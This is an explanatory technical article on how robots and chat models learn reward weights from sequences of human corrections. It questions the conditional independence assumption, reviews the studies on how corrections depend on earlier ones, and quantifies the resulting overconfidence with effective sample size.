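# Learning from sequences of human corrections that depend on one another

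## What does it mean to treat corrections as independent?

Learning from corrections is a branch of robotics and machine learning concerned with how a robot or a chat model can work out what a person wants when the person steps in to change what it is doing. A correction is the person's act, such as a push on a robot's arm, an edit to a draft, or the message "shorter, please". The learner is the robot or model that learns from it. People often correct several times in a row, and many methods count every correction as a separate piece of evidence.

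A robot arm is carrying a coffee mug from a cabinet to a table, so high that a fall would break the mug, and the mug's owner pushes the arm down. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) begins with this case. Control methods of the time treated such a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way like a spring and returned to its old path once the person let go, so the person had to push again. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that the push carries information about the whole task, and that the arm should keep the mug low from then on.

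To learn from the push, the robot needs a description of what people might care about. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the mug's closeness to the table, its tilt, or the length of the path. Each feature has a reward weight, a number for how much this person cares about it, and θ is the list of these weights. The robot has to estimate the θ that the person acts on. Before any push, the robot has a prior, which gives a probability for each candidate θ. The likelihood is the probability of the observed push if a given θ were the true one. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the robot's probability for each θ after the push.

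Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, ran a simulation with two candidates for the weight on closeness to the table, 0 and 1, and gave 1 a prior probability of 0.1. Suppose, for illustration, that a downward push is four times as probable if the weight is 1 as if it is 0. One push then raises the probability that the weight is 1 to about 0.31, a second raises it to 0.64, and a third to about 0.88. Using the full factor of four each time assumes that, for a given θ, earlier pushes don't affect the probability of the next one. If the second push was only the tail end of the first, a factor of four overstates the evidence it adds.

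### From a push to a new estimate

Losey and colleagues gathered the 2017 method and a variant from 2018 into one derivation. It is still the usual starting point: *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) names the original method first among those that learn from pushes. The robot scores a trajectory ξ, the full series of positions from cabinet to table, by totalling each feature along the way and weighting the totals:

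$$R(\xi;\theta)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

Here Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals. The robot plans the trajectory ξ_r that has the highest reward under θ̂, its current estimate of the weights.

Computing the best possible response to a push is hard because the robot can't observe θ and because the push both moves the arm and provides information about θ. Exact solvers are too slow to use while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues used three approximations. The robot plans as if it were about to learn θ, so it never experiments to learn it. It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of the full posterior. It also compares whole trajectories instead of valuing each small movement separately.

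A push is a force at one moment, and the robot has to guess what path the person had in mind. The method spreads the push along the plan:

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U_h$$

U_h is the person's force, which is zero at every moment except the present one, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point of the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly between a fixed start and end instead of moving only at the point under the person's hand. The resulting path, ξ_h, is the intended trajectory.

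Next comes a model of the person:

$$P(\xi_h\mid\xi_r,\theta)\propto\exp\left(R(\xi_h;\theta)-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2\right)$$

A person with weights θ is most likely to push towards trajectories with a high reward. The λ term makes big departures from the plan improbable, because they take effort. Clumsy or mistaken pushes remain possible, but their probability falls exponentially as they get worse. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one such formula covers pushes, demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories and even switching a robot off. These kinds of feedback differ in the set of options the person chose from, which for a push is every push the person could have given. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models corrections in the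 same way.

All of this concerns a single push. For several, the method multiplies the likelihoods. If L(θ) is the likelihood of all the pushes up to time step t taken together, then

$$L(\theta)=\prod_{\tau=0}^{t}P(\xi_h^\tau\mid\xi_r^\tau,\theta)$$

This line needs the independence assumption, which Losey and colleagues state openly in the clause "If we assume that the observations are conditionally independent". A footnote cites *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), which drops the assumption and models the sequence as a whole. The 2017 paper makes the same assumption at the same point.

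What remains is algebra. Each likelihood needs a normalising constant, an integral over every trajectory that the person might have intended. Losey and colleagues approximate it with Laplace's method, which replaces the awkward integral by a bell curve around the planned trajectory. The likelihood of one push then reduces to

$$\exp\left(R(\xi_h;\theta)-R(\xi_r;\theta)-\lambda\lVert\xi_h-\xi_r\rVert^2\right)$$

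The effort term does not contain θ, so it has no influence on the estimate. The prior is another bell curve, centred on the initial estimate θ̂⁰ with variance α. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the best estimate is the θ that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\theta\cdot\left[\Phi(\xi_h^\tau)-\Phi(\xi_r^\tau)\right]-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta^0\rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ̂⁰ plus α times the sum of the feature differences. Written one push at a time, that is

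$$\hat\theta^{t+1}=\hat\theta^t+\alpha\left[\Phi(\xi_h^t)-\Phi(\xi_r^t)\right]$$

If the planned path scores 0.2 on closeness to the table and the intended path scores 0.5, then with α set to 1, the weight on closeness goes up by 0.3. If the same push tips the mug, the weight on tilt changes too.

The sum treats corrections as independent, so once the robot has recorded its pairs of planned and intended trajectories, shuffling them doesn't change the final estimate. Two identical differences between planned and intended trajectories move the weights exactly twice as far as one, and two opposite differences cancel. The sum has one term per time step rather than per human act, so one long shove counts as several observations.

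The method worked despite this. In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, Losey and colleagues found that people spent less effort and less time correcting a robot that learned in this way than one that only yielded to a push and then sprang back. This was true in all three household tasks. But each task had only one unknown weight, so a push could not teach the robot something false about a second weight, and later pushes had little to correct.

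### The same rule without a model of the person

The additive update is older than this derivation. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed it for systems such as search engines and called it the preference perceptron. In coactive learning, the system shows the user a result, the user returns a somewhat better one, and the system adds the difference between their features to its weights. For example, if a search engine shows a ranking and the user clicks on the second and fourth results, the clicks imply a better ranking with those two at the top. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applied the idea to robot arms. Losey and colleagues point out that their update is the preference perceptron if the intended trajectory is the planned one with a single point moved.

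Shivaswamy and Joachims justify the rule quite differently, though. They need no probabilities for the user's behaviour. They ask only that each returned result close at least a fraction κ of the gap between what the system showed and the best possible result, apart from a shortfall s_t in round t. The average regret, meaning the average size of that gap over T rounds, is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\kappa T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t+\frac{2B\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\kappa\sqrt{T}}$$

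where B limits the size of the feature lists and θ* is the true set of weights. The proof compares two facts about the running sum of feature differences. Its length can grow no faster than the square root of T, because the system always shows what looks best under its current weights. Its overlap with θ* equals the total improvement that the user has supplied. Neither step requires the rounds to be independent.

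So someone who doubts the independence assumption can still use the additive rule, but can no longer interpret it as finding the peak of a posterior. The coactive guarantee instead requires every correction to be more or less an improvement. If a person makes things worse for a moment with one push, intending to repair the damage with the next, that push enters the bound as a shortfall.

In their test on real users, Shivaswamy and Joachims avoided the question of how one click depends on another by treating a whole chain of actions as one correction. They took search records from 16 students and grouped each student's queries into chains, one per question. They then moved every result the student had clicked anywhere in the chain to the top of the first ranking. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

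The preference perceptron also yields a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) adds one with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The filter replaces the fixed step α with a matrix that depends on how uncertain the current estimate is. Even before the person makes a correction, the filter can compute how much uncertainty will remain after it. The independence assumption matters more here than in the perceptron's update, because a filter that treats linked corrections as independent evidence becomes overconfident.

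### What the assumption claims

"The corrections are independent" can mean several things, and only one of them is in dispute.

One person's corrections are never independent in the sense of being unrelated, because the same wishes produce them all. If the first correction did not help an observer predict the later ones, there would be nothing to learn from it. Similarly, ten heads in a row from a bent coin make an eleventh more probable, because they reveal the bend.

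Conditional independence is a narrower claim. For someone who already knows how the coin is bent, the ten heads say nothing more about the eleventh toss. For corrections, the things to hold fixed are the reward weights and the learner's current behaviour. Write c_k for the k-th correction and b_k for what the learner was doing when it came. The rules of probability allow anyone to write the likelihood of a whole sequence as a product of factors

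$$P(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1},b_k,\theta)$$

without assuming anything. The assumption consists in deleting the history:

$$P(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1},b_k,\theta)=P(c_k\mid b_k,\theta)$$

Much of the argument in this field is about that deletion. Earlier corrections and the current one may still be closely related, as long as θ and what the robot is doing account for the whole relationship. Li and colleagues overstate the assumption when they explain it as the view that the corrections have no relationship.

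Independence is a separate assumption from identical distribution, which means that every correction is drawn from the same pool. People confuse the two, and the abbreviation "iid", for "independent and identically distributed", combines them. The robot method does not need the corrections to be identically distributed, and they are not, because how a person pushes depends on where the arm is heading, and the arm's plan changes after every update. Shivaswamy and Joachims remark that earlier methods for learning from pairs did require iid data.

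Including b_k lets the product account for some of the dependence between corrections. Suppose the first push lowers the mug's planned path by ten centimetres. The person is now less likely to push down again, and if they do, the push will probably be smaller. The product handles this correctly because it compares the second push with the plan as it stands after the first, not with the robot's original plan. The formula therefore covers any dependence that arises because a push changes the robot's motion, but it leaves out dependence that comes from the person, such as a habit, a memory of the last push, or a plan to fix one thing now and another in a moment.

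Habit alone can violate the independence assumption. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) describe someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, even though route B is the best. A noisily rational model with a known reward still predicts route B on the fifth day with high confidence, because past choices add no information once the reward and current state are fixed. Most observers would predict route A. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore assume that a person chooses a whole way of behaving once, with better ways more probable, and then sticks to it. Their model predicted the behavior of real players in the cooking game Overcooked far better than the noisily rational model did. This shows that people's departures from the best action persist over time, but because the players were cooking together rather than correcting a robot,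 it doesn't show how strongly this affects corrections.

The independence of irrelevant alternatives, despite its similar name, is an assumption about a single choice rather than about how corrections relate to one another. It holds when a person's relative preference between two options does not change as another option is added. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) proved that this assumption, together with a few other axioms, implies the exponential form of the noisily rational model, and noted that it fails when options resemble one another. A model of the person could satisfy the assumption at every correction and still be wrong about how each correction depends on the earlier ones.

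### The same assumption in chat

Developers of chat models make the same move with different data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score replies so that its scores agree with their choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

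$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the reply that the person preferred, y_l the other reply, and r the reward. The probability is one half when the two rewards are equal, and it approaches one as the reward for y_w rises further above the reward for y_l. This is the same model of a noisily rational person, with only two options. Training maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all pairs (or their average, which is equivalent), and this sum is the logarithm of the product of the likelihoods.

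If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the formula depends on a pair of replies only through the difference between their features, just as the robot's update depends on Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). In practice, the two methods differ because σ flattens out, so a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely changes the weights. The robot's additive rule doesn't shrink updates in this way and relies on the person to stop pushing when the mug is low enough.

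A correction can easily be turned into a preference pair. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treat a user's edit of a model's draft as evidence that the edited text is better than the draft, though not necessarily ideal. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, do the equivalent for robots, with 876 corrections from 120 people. In one version, they match the corrected and planned paths at 30 points, so a single correction supplies 30 pairs. The log-likelihood sums over all 30 as if each were a separate judgement. When they score candidate goals, they divide by the number of pairs, which at least keeps a correction from counting more because it yields more pairs.

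Chat developers ran into the problem when training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. Nine replies make 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking already determine the other 28. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass. The developers instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging them also keeps prompts with many replies from dominating the training.

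That remedy covers pairs that share a prompt, but not pairs from different points in a conversation. For example, a user might ask for a shorter reply in the third message and complain about missing dates in the fifth. The prompt for the later pair can include the earlier messages, which then serve the same purpose as the robot's planned trajectory. But the training loss still scores the two judgements separately and doesn't represent the complaint about the dates as a consequence of the request for brevity.

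### Four ways in which one correction can bear on another

Later corrections stand in different relations to earlier ones, and multiplying likelihoods suits some of them better than others.

| Relation | What the later correction does | Robot arm | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks for the same thing again | The mug is still too high, so the person pushes it down again | "Shorter, please", then "I said shorter" |
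| Refinement | Adjusts or narrows the earlier correction and leaves its aim in force | After pushing the mug down, the person raises it a little so that it clears a book | "Shorter", then "about 100 words" |
| Compensating correction | Repairs a side effect of the earlier correction | The downward push has tipped the mug, so the person levels it | "Shorter", then "put the dates back in" |
| Retraction | Withdraws the earlier correction | The person lifts the mug back to its old height | "Shorter", then "actually, the long version was better" |

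Repeated corrections can still be conditionally independent. If the arm has already replanned and the person still pushes down, the second push is evidence that the first update was too small. If the arm has not had time to react, or the model did not act on the first message, the repeat adds little information beyond the first correction. Refinement does little harm when the robot sums its updates, because a large step down followed by a small step up leaves the weight at a sensible value in between.

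Treating corrections as independent does more damage when some corrections compensate for others. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a simulated person who wanted the cup lower also tended to pull it towards their own body by mistake. A robot that updated every weight treated the pull as intentional, so the person had to undo it with later corrections. The person corrected this robot during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that changed only the weight of the feature that had moved most. That fix works when the side effect is the smaller of the two changes. Li and colleagues describe a task in which the person cannot avoid the side effect. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries, and the person can guide only one arm at a time. Steering the first arm away from an obstacle squeezes the bag, and moving the second arm restores its shape. A learner that interprets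 the first push on its own wrongly infers that the person doesn't mind squeezing the bag.

When a person retracts a correction, the product still includes both corrections, so they offset each other. In the mug example, a push down multiplies the odds by four and an equally informative push up divides them by four. The robot returns to a probability of 0.1, as if nobody had touched it, even though the person has tried the low path and rejected it.

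A correction doesn't show how it relates to earlier ones. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm down and then nudges it up. They may want the mug it is carrying to be low but not quite so low, they may be fixing a mistake in the last few centimetres of the first push, or they may have changed their mind about lowering the mug at all. The arm's sensors can register the same force in each case.

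## How do people's physical corrections depend on what came before?

Under the independence assumption, a correction may depend on what the person wants and what the learner is currently doing, but not on earlier corrections. An experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gave early evidence that people also take the past into account. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After each step, they gave feedback with a slider that ran from punishment (−50) to praise and treats (+50).

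The researchers had programmed all the dog's walks in advance, so it did not learn from the trainers. They told each trainer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. Bad dogs walked straight through the green area, alright dogs took a detour around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the trainers were judging the same first step. Trainers who had seen a bad dog rated that step +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 for those who had seen an alright dog and −10.8 for those who had seen a good dog. The bad-dog group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings also varied widely within each group, so the dog's earlier behavior affected how likely trainers were to praise it but did not fully determine their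 ratings.

Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they get tired. Tiredness can't explain the dog result, since all three groups had trained for the same number of rounds.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that feedback measures improvement over what the learner usually does. Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for this, the advantage function:

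$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

π is the learner's policy, its usual way of choosing actions. Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then acting as usual, and V is the value of acting as usual from s onward. The detour has a positive advantage for a dog that usually tramples the green and a negative one for a dog that usually takes the best path. For a dog that always takes the detour, the advantage is zero, yet that dog received the lowest average rating. Its trainers seem to have punished it for failing to improve, which the formula does not predict.

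A robot can unlearn a behaviour if its learning method ignores this dependence. An older method, TAMER, treats each piece of feedback as an example of a fixed score for an action. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession. When they later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot drove off, because that reward was lower than the score it had stored. This would happen often to a trainer who praises less once a behaviour is reliable. The researchers' own method, COACH, changes the policy in proportion to the feedback, so any reward strengthens the behaviour. One of them used it to teach the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each.

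### Competent and incompetent robots

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of dependence in physical corrections instead of slider ratings. Each of their 60 participants watched a robot arm try to place 64 shapes, one at a time, into holes of matching colour. Participants could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they chose. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. In half of the planned failures, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes.

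The arm also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion was short and efficient. Legible motion exaggerated the path so an observer could guess the target early. In illegible motion, the arm first headed towards places other than the target. Each combination of competence and motion had ten participants.

The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the arm followed preset plans, and everyone received the maximum payment. Corrections therefore did not change the robot's plans for later trials, and both robots had the same kind of planned failures.

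Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot, and so to correct it late and miss some of its failures. They expected distrust of the incompetent robot to produce needless corrections. They report the reverse:

| | Robot that succeeds in 25% of trials | Robot that succeeds in 75% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people left uncorrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

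Their explanation is that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but are more lenient with an incompetent one and wait until it is clearly about to fail.

People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the misses. The gap between the robots also didn't close as people got to know them. Excluding the first 32 trials, people missed 8.2% of the incompetent robot's failures and 0.8% of the competent one's. The rate of needless corrections was 2.1% for the incompetent robot and 9.1% for the competent one.

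The published rates are inconsistent, however. Someone supervising the 25% robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. A person who missed 11.3% of the failures would leave about five uncorrected, so failures should make up about a quarter of the trials they left alone. Wang and colleagues report 4.1%. For the 75% robot, the same calculation gives about 1%, but they report 7.1%. Swapping the two robots' labels changes the calculated figures to 3.7% and 8.6%, which are close to the reported ones, and would mean the original hypotheses were right. The paper does not give enough detail to tell whether the labels were swapped. With either labelling, the robot's record changed how people corrected it.

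The results on timing give some support to the reported direction. The labels look sound, because 1,411 of the 1,950 corrections went to the robot labelled incompetent, as expected. With legible motion, people stopped the competent robot when 16.1% of its path remained, and the incompetent one when only 4.4% remained. With predictable motion, the figures were 14.2% and 4.6%. Waiting that long lets more failures through, while stepping in early sometimes stops a robot that was about to succeed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the timing analysis treats all 1,950 corrections as independent although they come from only 60 people, which may make the differences look more certain than they are.

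The study also tested the trade-off between precision and effort that the robot method represents with its λ term. People who pushed harder tended to leave the gripper closer to the right place, but the correlations were small, between 0.01 and 0.18. For the incompetent robot, the correlation was significantly weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion. A learner that gives effort one fixed weight therefore makes a further simplification.

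### When people step in

The same laboratory at Yale then asked whether the timing of an intervention is informative. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 7,435 trials, with 3,585 corrections, from 120 people doing the same placing task. They first trained a transformer, a neural network for sequences, to predict when a person would intervene. At each time step, the network received seven features of the robot's motion, including how well the arm's velocity matched a smooth path to the goal, how steady that velocity was, and how far the arm still had to go. It then output the probability that the person had intervened by then.

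For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on a single feature, path efficiency, to represent the usual noisily rational model. The network with seven features predicted interventions better, especially late ones. Removing the distance-to-goal feature improved most of its predictions, so people may pay more attention to how the arm moves than to how far it has to go.

A model of timing can be run backwards with Bayes' rule. If ξ is the robot's planned path, t_c the moment of intervention and g a possible goal, and all goals are equally likely beforehand, then

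$$P(g\mid t_c,\xi)\propto P(t_c\mid g,\xi)$$

If a robot arm is heading straight for the red hole and the person grabs it, red becomes less likely as the goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald combined this inference from timing with a second model, which infers the goal from where the person grabs the gripper and which way they first move it. They raised the timing probability to the power 0.8 and the spatial one to the power 0.2 before multiplying them, which reduced the influence of both, especially the spatial one.

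The combined timing and spatial model inferred the goal better than either model alone when the data included only corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path. When the data also included the latest corrections, the combined model did worse than the spatial model alone. Timing also failed to help once the robot knew where the person had let go of the gripper, because people usually let go very near the goal. The benefit is therefore limited to the early part of a correction that is made early in the path. Only 876 corrections, about a quarter of the total, fell within the first 90% of the path.

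Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that decisions to intervene are "non-Markovian", meaning they depend on the path so far as well as on the current state. Their comparison does not establish this, because both networks received the whole sequence. The better result shows only that more features help. Testing whether the path matters would require a network that receives only data from the present moment.

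In their later paper on temporal preferences, Wang and Fitzgerald use those 876 early corrections to learn a value function V, which scores the robot's state at each moment as the person might. Two sources of preference pairs train it. After the intervention, the corrected path should score higher than the path it replaced. Before the intervention, no correction is available to compare with, so the researchers had to guess how a person's opinion changes on the way to stepping in. One hypothesis is steady decline. If x_t describes the robot's state at time t, then

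$$V(x_t)>V(x_{t+1})\quad\text{for every } t<t_c$$

so each moment before the intervention counts as better than the next. The other hypothesis, peak-and-drop, has the value rise while the robot seems to be making progress and then fall. Since nobody observes the peak, the method alternates between estimating where it lies and refitting V.

Steady decline did better than peak-and-drop at inferring the goal and at forecasting how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. Comparing each moment only with the next one generally worked better than comparing all pairs of moments. The form of V mattered even more. Wang and Fitzgerald measured the mismatch between the inferred goals and the true one with KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. When they compared consecutive moments after the intervention, the divergence was 0.07 with a small neural network and 1.57 with a weighted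 sum of features, the form of reward used in the robot method.

Their combined model has two value functions, one for when people correct and one for how. The baseline adapts an earlier method, MILE, which models people as intervening when they value their preferred behaviour sufficiently more than the behaviour they expect from the robot. The combined model significantly outperformed this baseline at both inferring goals and forecasting. But it was not significantly better at inferring goals than using only the pairs from after the intervention, and it was no better at forecasting than using steady decline alone. When tested on people whose corrections were not in the training data, the combined model performed about as well as before, but the baseline became worse at inferring goals.

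Wang and Fitzgerald also shuffled the order of the values that the forecaster received. The forecaster's errors grew for five of the six models, so the order carries information. But shuffling also hides which value is the latest, which would hurt the forecast even if people reacted only to the present. The forecasts were also easier than a working robot's would be, because the forecaster knew the true goal and every test path ended in a correction. They have not yet tried the learned values on a robot that updates its behaviour.

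*Q-OIL* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a simulated robot that was actually learning. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised it on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress had stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so even a well-timed intervention is noisy evidence of what the robot should do.

### Reactions to repeated errors

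If people react less to each further error, a learner that treats more forceful corrections as more important will undervalue later ones. Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) saw signs of such weakening reactions in *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*. Their 42 participants told a "trainee robot", played by a human actor in mirrored sunglasses, which of four baskets to put each of twelve items of clothing in. For 26 participants, the actor made deliberate mistakes on items 5, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12.

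People usually reacted more strongly to the first mistake than to the last. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor at the first mistake, but at the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Others raised their voices or gave more exact instructions, such as "the one that's directly in front of that one 45 degrees". Barnard and colleagues describe the weakening from video without measuring its size, and the participants were responding to a person. Still, the examples suggest that surprise can fade while instructions become more precise.

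A coffee-making robot in a university hallway drew a wider range of reactions. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left it there for about three weeks without an experimenter and recorded 49 people in 39 interactions. The robot made 43 errors, some planned and some not, and people visibly reacted to all but one. Thirteen interactions contained more than one error. In six of these, people disengaged by looking at a phone or walking away, and in nine they physically helped the robot, for example by grabbing a cup for it.

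Reactions also became more explicit when an uncorrected error led to further trouble. One participant said "Oh no" when the robot dropped a coffee capsule, and later explained that it could not brew without one. Of the seven people who came back, three reacted to the robot working correctly because they remembered an earlier error ("oh it worked this time"). Most of these reactions were not corrections, but they make it implausible that feedback simply fades with repetition, which led some people to give up and others to do more.

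### Whether the robot's current behaviour explains the dependence

The robot method already compares each push with the robot's current plan. How much of the dependence this removes varies from case to case.

Conditioning on current behaviour can remove most of a correction's dependence on the path so far, if "current behaviour" means the whole movement from its start. The model then conditions on any earlier stall or wrong turn, which a model that uses only the arm's present position would leave out.

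The dog and the placing robot are harder. Every dog took the same first step in the third round, and the two arms failed in the same ways, so a model that knows only the current movement predicts the same feedback in each case. The difference came from what people had seen or heard earlier. The remedy is to hold fixed everything the robot has done so far. In the notation of the previous section, where c_k is the k-th correction and b_k the robot's behaviour at the time, the assumption becomes

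$$P(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1},b_1,\dots,b_k,\theta)=P(c_k\mid b_1,\dots,b_k,\theta)$$

All the findings on competence are compatible with this weaker assumption, but they still count against the usual one. Suppose a learner knows the arm's current path and remembers that the person corrected the arm in most of the last twenty trials, but knows nothing else about the robot. The robot is then probably incompetent, so, given the timing results, the next correction will probably come late. Earlier corrections therefore help predict the next one, even if the person is reacting only to the robot.

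A full record of the robot's behaviour may not be enough to explain people's corrections, because people act on what they believe about the robot. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. Some of the robots learned nothing, but scripted gaze and responses made them appear to learn, and their teachers still changed their demonstrations, exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing. In the dog experiment, the trainers had also heard in advance whether their dog was good or bad, which a record of its movements would not show. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers have to estimate the learner's policy from the actions they see. COACH uses the real policy, which can differ from the trainer's estimate.

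People's beliefs about a robot do not always change how they teach it, though. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) had 40 people teach a robot the names of household objects over five sessions. Half of the robots forgot the objects from earlier sessions and half remembered them. The robots' accuracy differed sharply, but there was no significant difference in how often people taught or re-taught them. With 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, and teaching object names is very different from pushing a robot's arm.

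If people's reactions weaken only because they get used to errors, the robot's past errors would account for the change. If they get tired of correcting, the number of corrections they have made also matters. The laundry study can't separate the two explanations, because errors and attempts to correct them increased together.

Researchers know much less about how one correction shapes the next. Participants in the Yale placing task could correct the arm several times in a trial, but both Wang and colleagues and Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald analysed only the first correction. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) follows whole series of changes, though people asked an assistive robot for them aloud instead of pushing it. People tended to watch first, then asked for frequent changes when the task was 15% to 30% complete, and finished with occasional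 small adjustments. In scratching and bathing tasks, they typically made over 80% of their changes before the task was 65% complete.

That looks like a large correction followed by refinements, but a person with no memory would produce the same pattern, since a robot that has moved closer to what the person wants needs fewer and smaller changes. The grocery-bag task of Li and colleagues provides clearer evidence, but they designed it to require a compensating correction.

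A direct test would compare people who have seen the same robot behaviour but given different corrections. The placing task comes close, because the robot's plans were preset and did not depend on whether the person had intervened in the previous trial. But a person who corrected the arm also saw it end up somewhere else, so a direct test would need to show everyone the same outcome.

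## What goes wrong when dependent corrections are counted as independent?

Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm down five times. Taken alone, each push is three times as probable if the person wants the mug low as if they don't care about its height, and the robot starts with even odds. If the pushes are conditionally independent, the robot can multiply the five ratios:

$$3\times3\times3\times3\times3=243$$

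Odds of 243 to 1 mean a probability of 99.6% that the person wants the mug low.

Now suppose the person glanced at the mug once, decided it was too high, and kept pushing only because the arm was slow to react. After the first push, the other four were bound to follow, whatever the person cares about. Each of those four has a ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. A robot that still multiplies the odds by 3 for each push counts one judgement five times. Its best guess is the same, but it puts the chance of being wrong at 1 in 244 instead of 1 in 4.

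### Effective sample size

Most real sequences probably fall somewhere between five fresh judgements and one judgement repeated. Survey statisticians have a formula for such cases, because people from the same village or school tend to give similar answers. Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, measure how closely the errors of two observations from the same group resemble each other. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For corrections, an error is whatever the reward weights and the learner's current behaviour leave unexplained. If n observations each have variance σ², the variance of their average is

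$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, five corrections have a design effect of 3 and count as about 1.67 independent ones. Raising the ratio of 3 to the power 1.67 gives odds of about 6.2 to 1, or 86%. The effective sample size never exceeds 2, however often the person repeats the correction, so the probability can't rise above 90%. A robot that treats ten corrections as independent multiplies ten ratios of 3 and gets odds of 59,049 to 1.

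Raising the likelihood to a power in this way is a heuristic. It is exact if the errors follow a bell curve and every pair is equally correlated, but in other cases ρ alone doesn't determine the answer. Suppose the person is equally likely to make one judgement and repeat it four times or to make five fresh judgements. Each judgement leads to a downward push with probability 3/4 if the person wants the mug low and 1/4 if they don't care. The correlation between any two pushes is again 0.5, but five downward pushes now give odds of 3.9 to 1, or 80%, that the person wants the mug low. This is lower than 86% because five identical pushes suggest that the person is repeating one judgement.

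When groups are large, even a weak correlation matters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give the example of 1,000 people who rate a chat model's replies, in groups of 200 that share an employer and working conditions. If ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 20.9 and the 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. One person's deliberate corrections form a much smaller group, so ρ has to be higher to have a comparable effect. ρ can easily be that high when the robot treats each time step as an observation. If an arm logs 100 readings during one shove and ρ is 0.9, they provide as much information as 1.1 independent readings.

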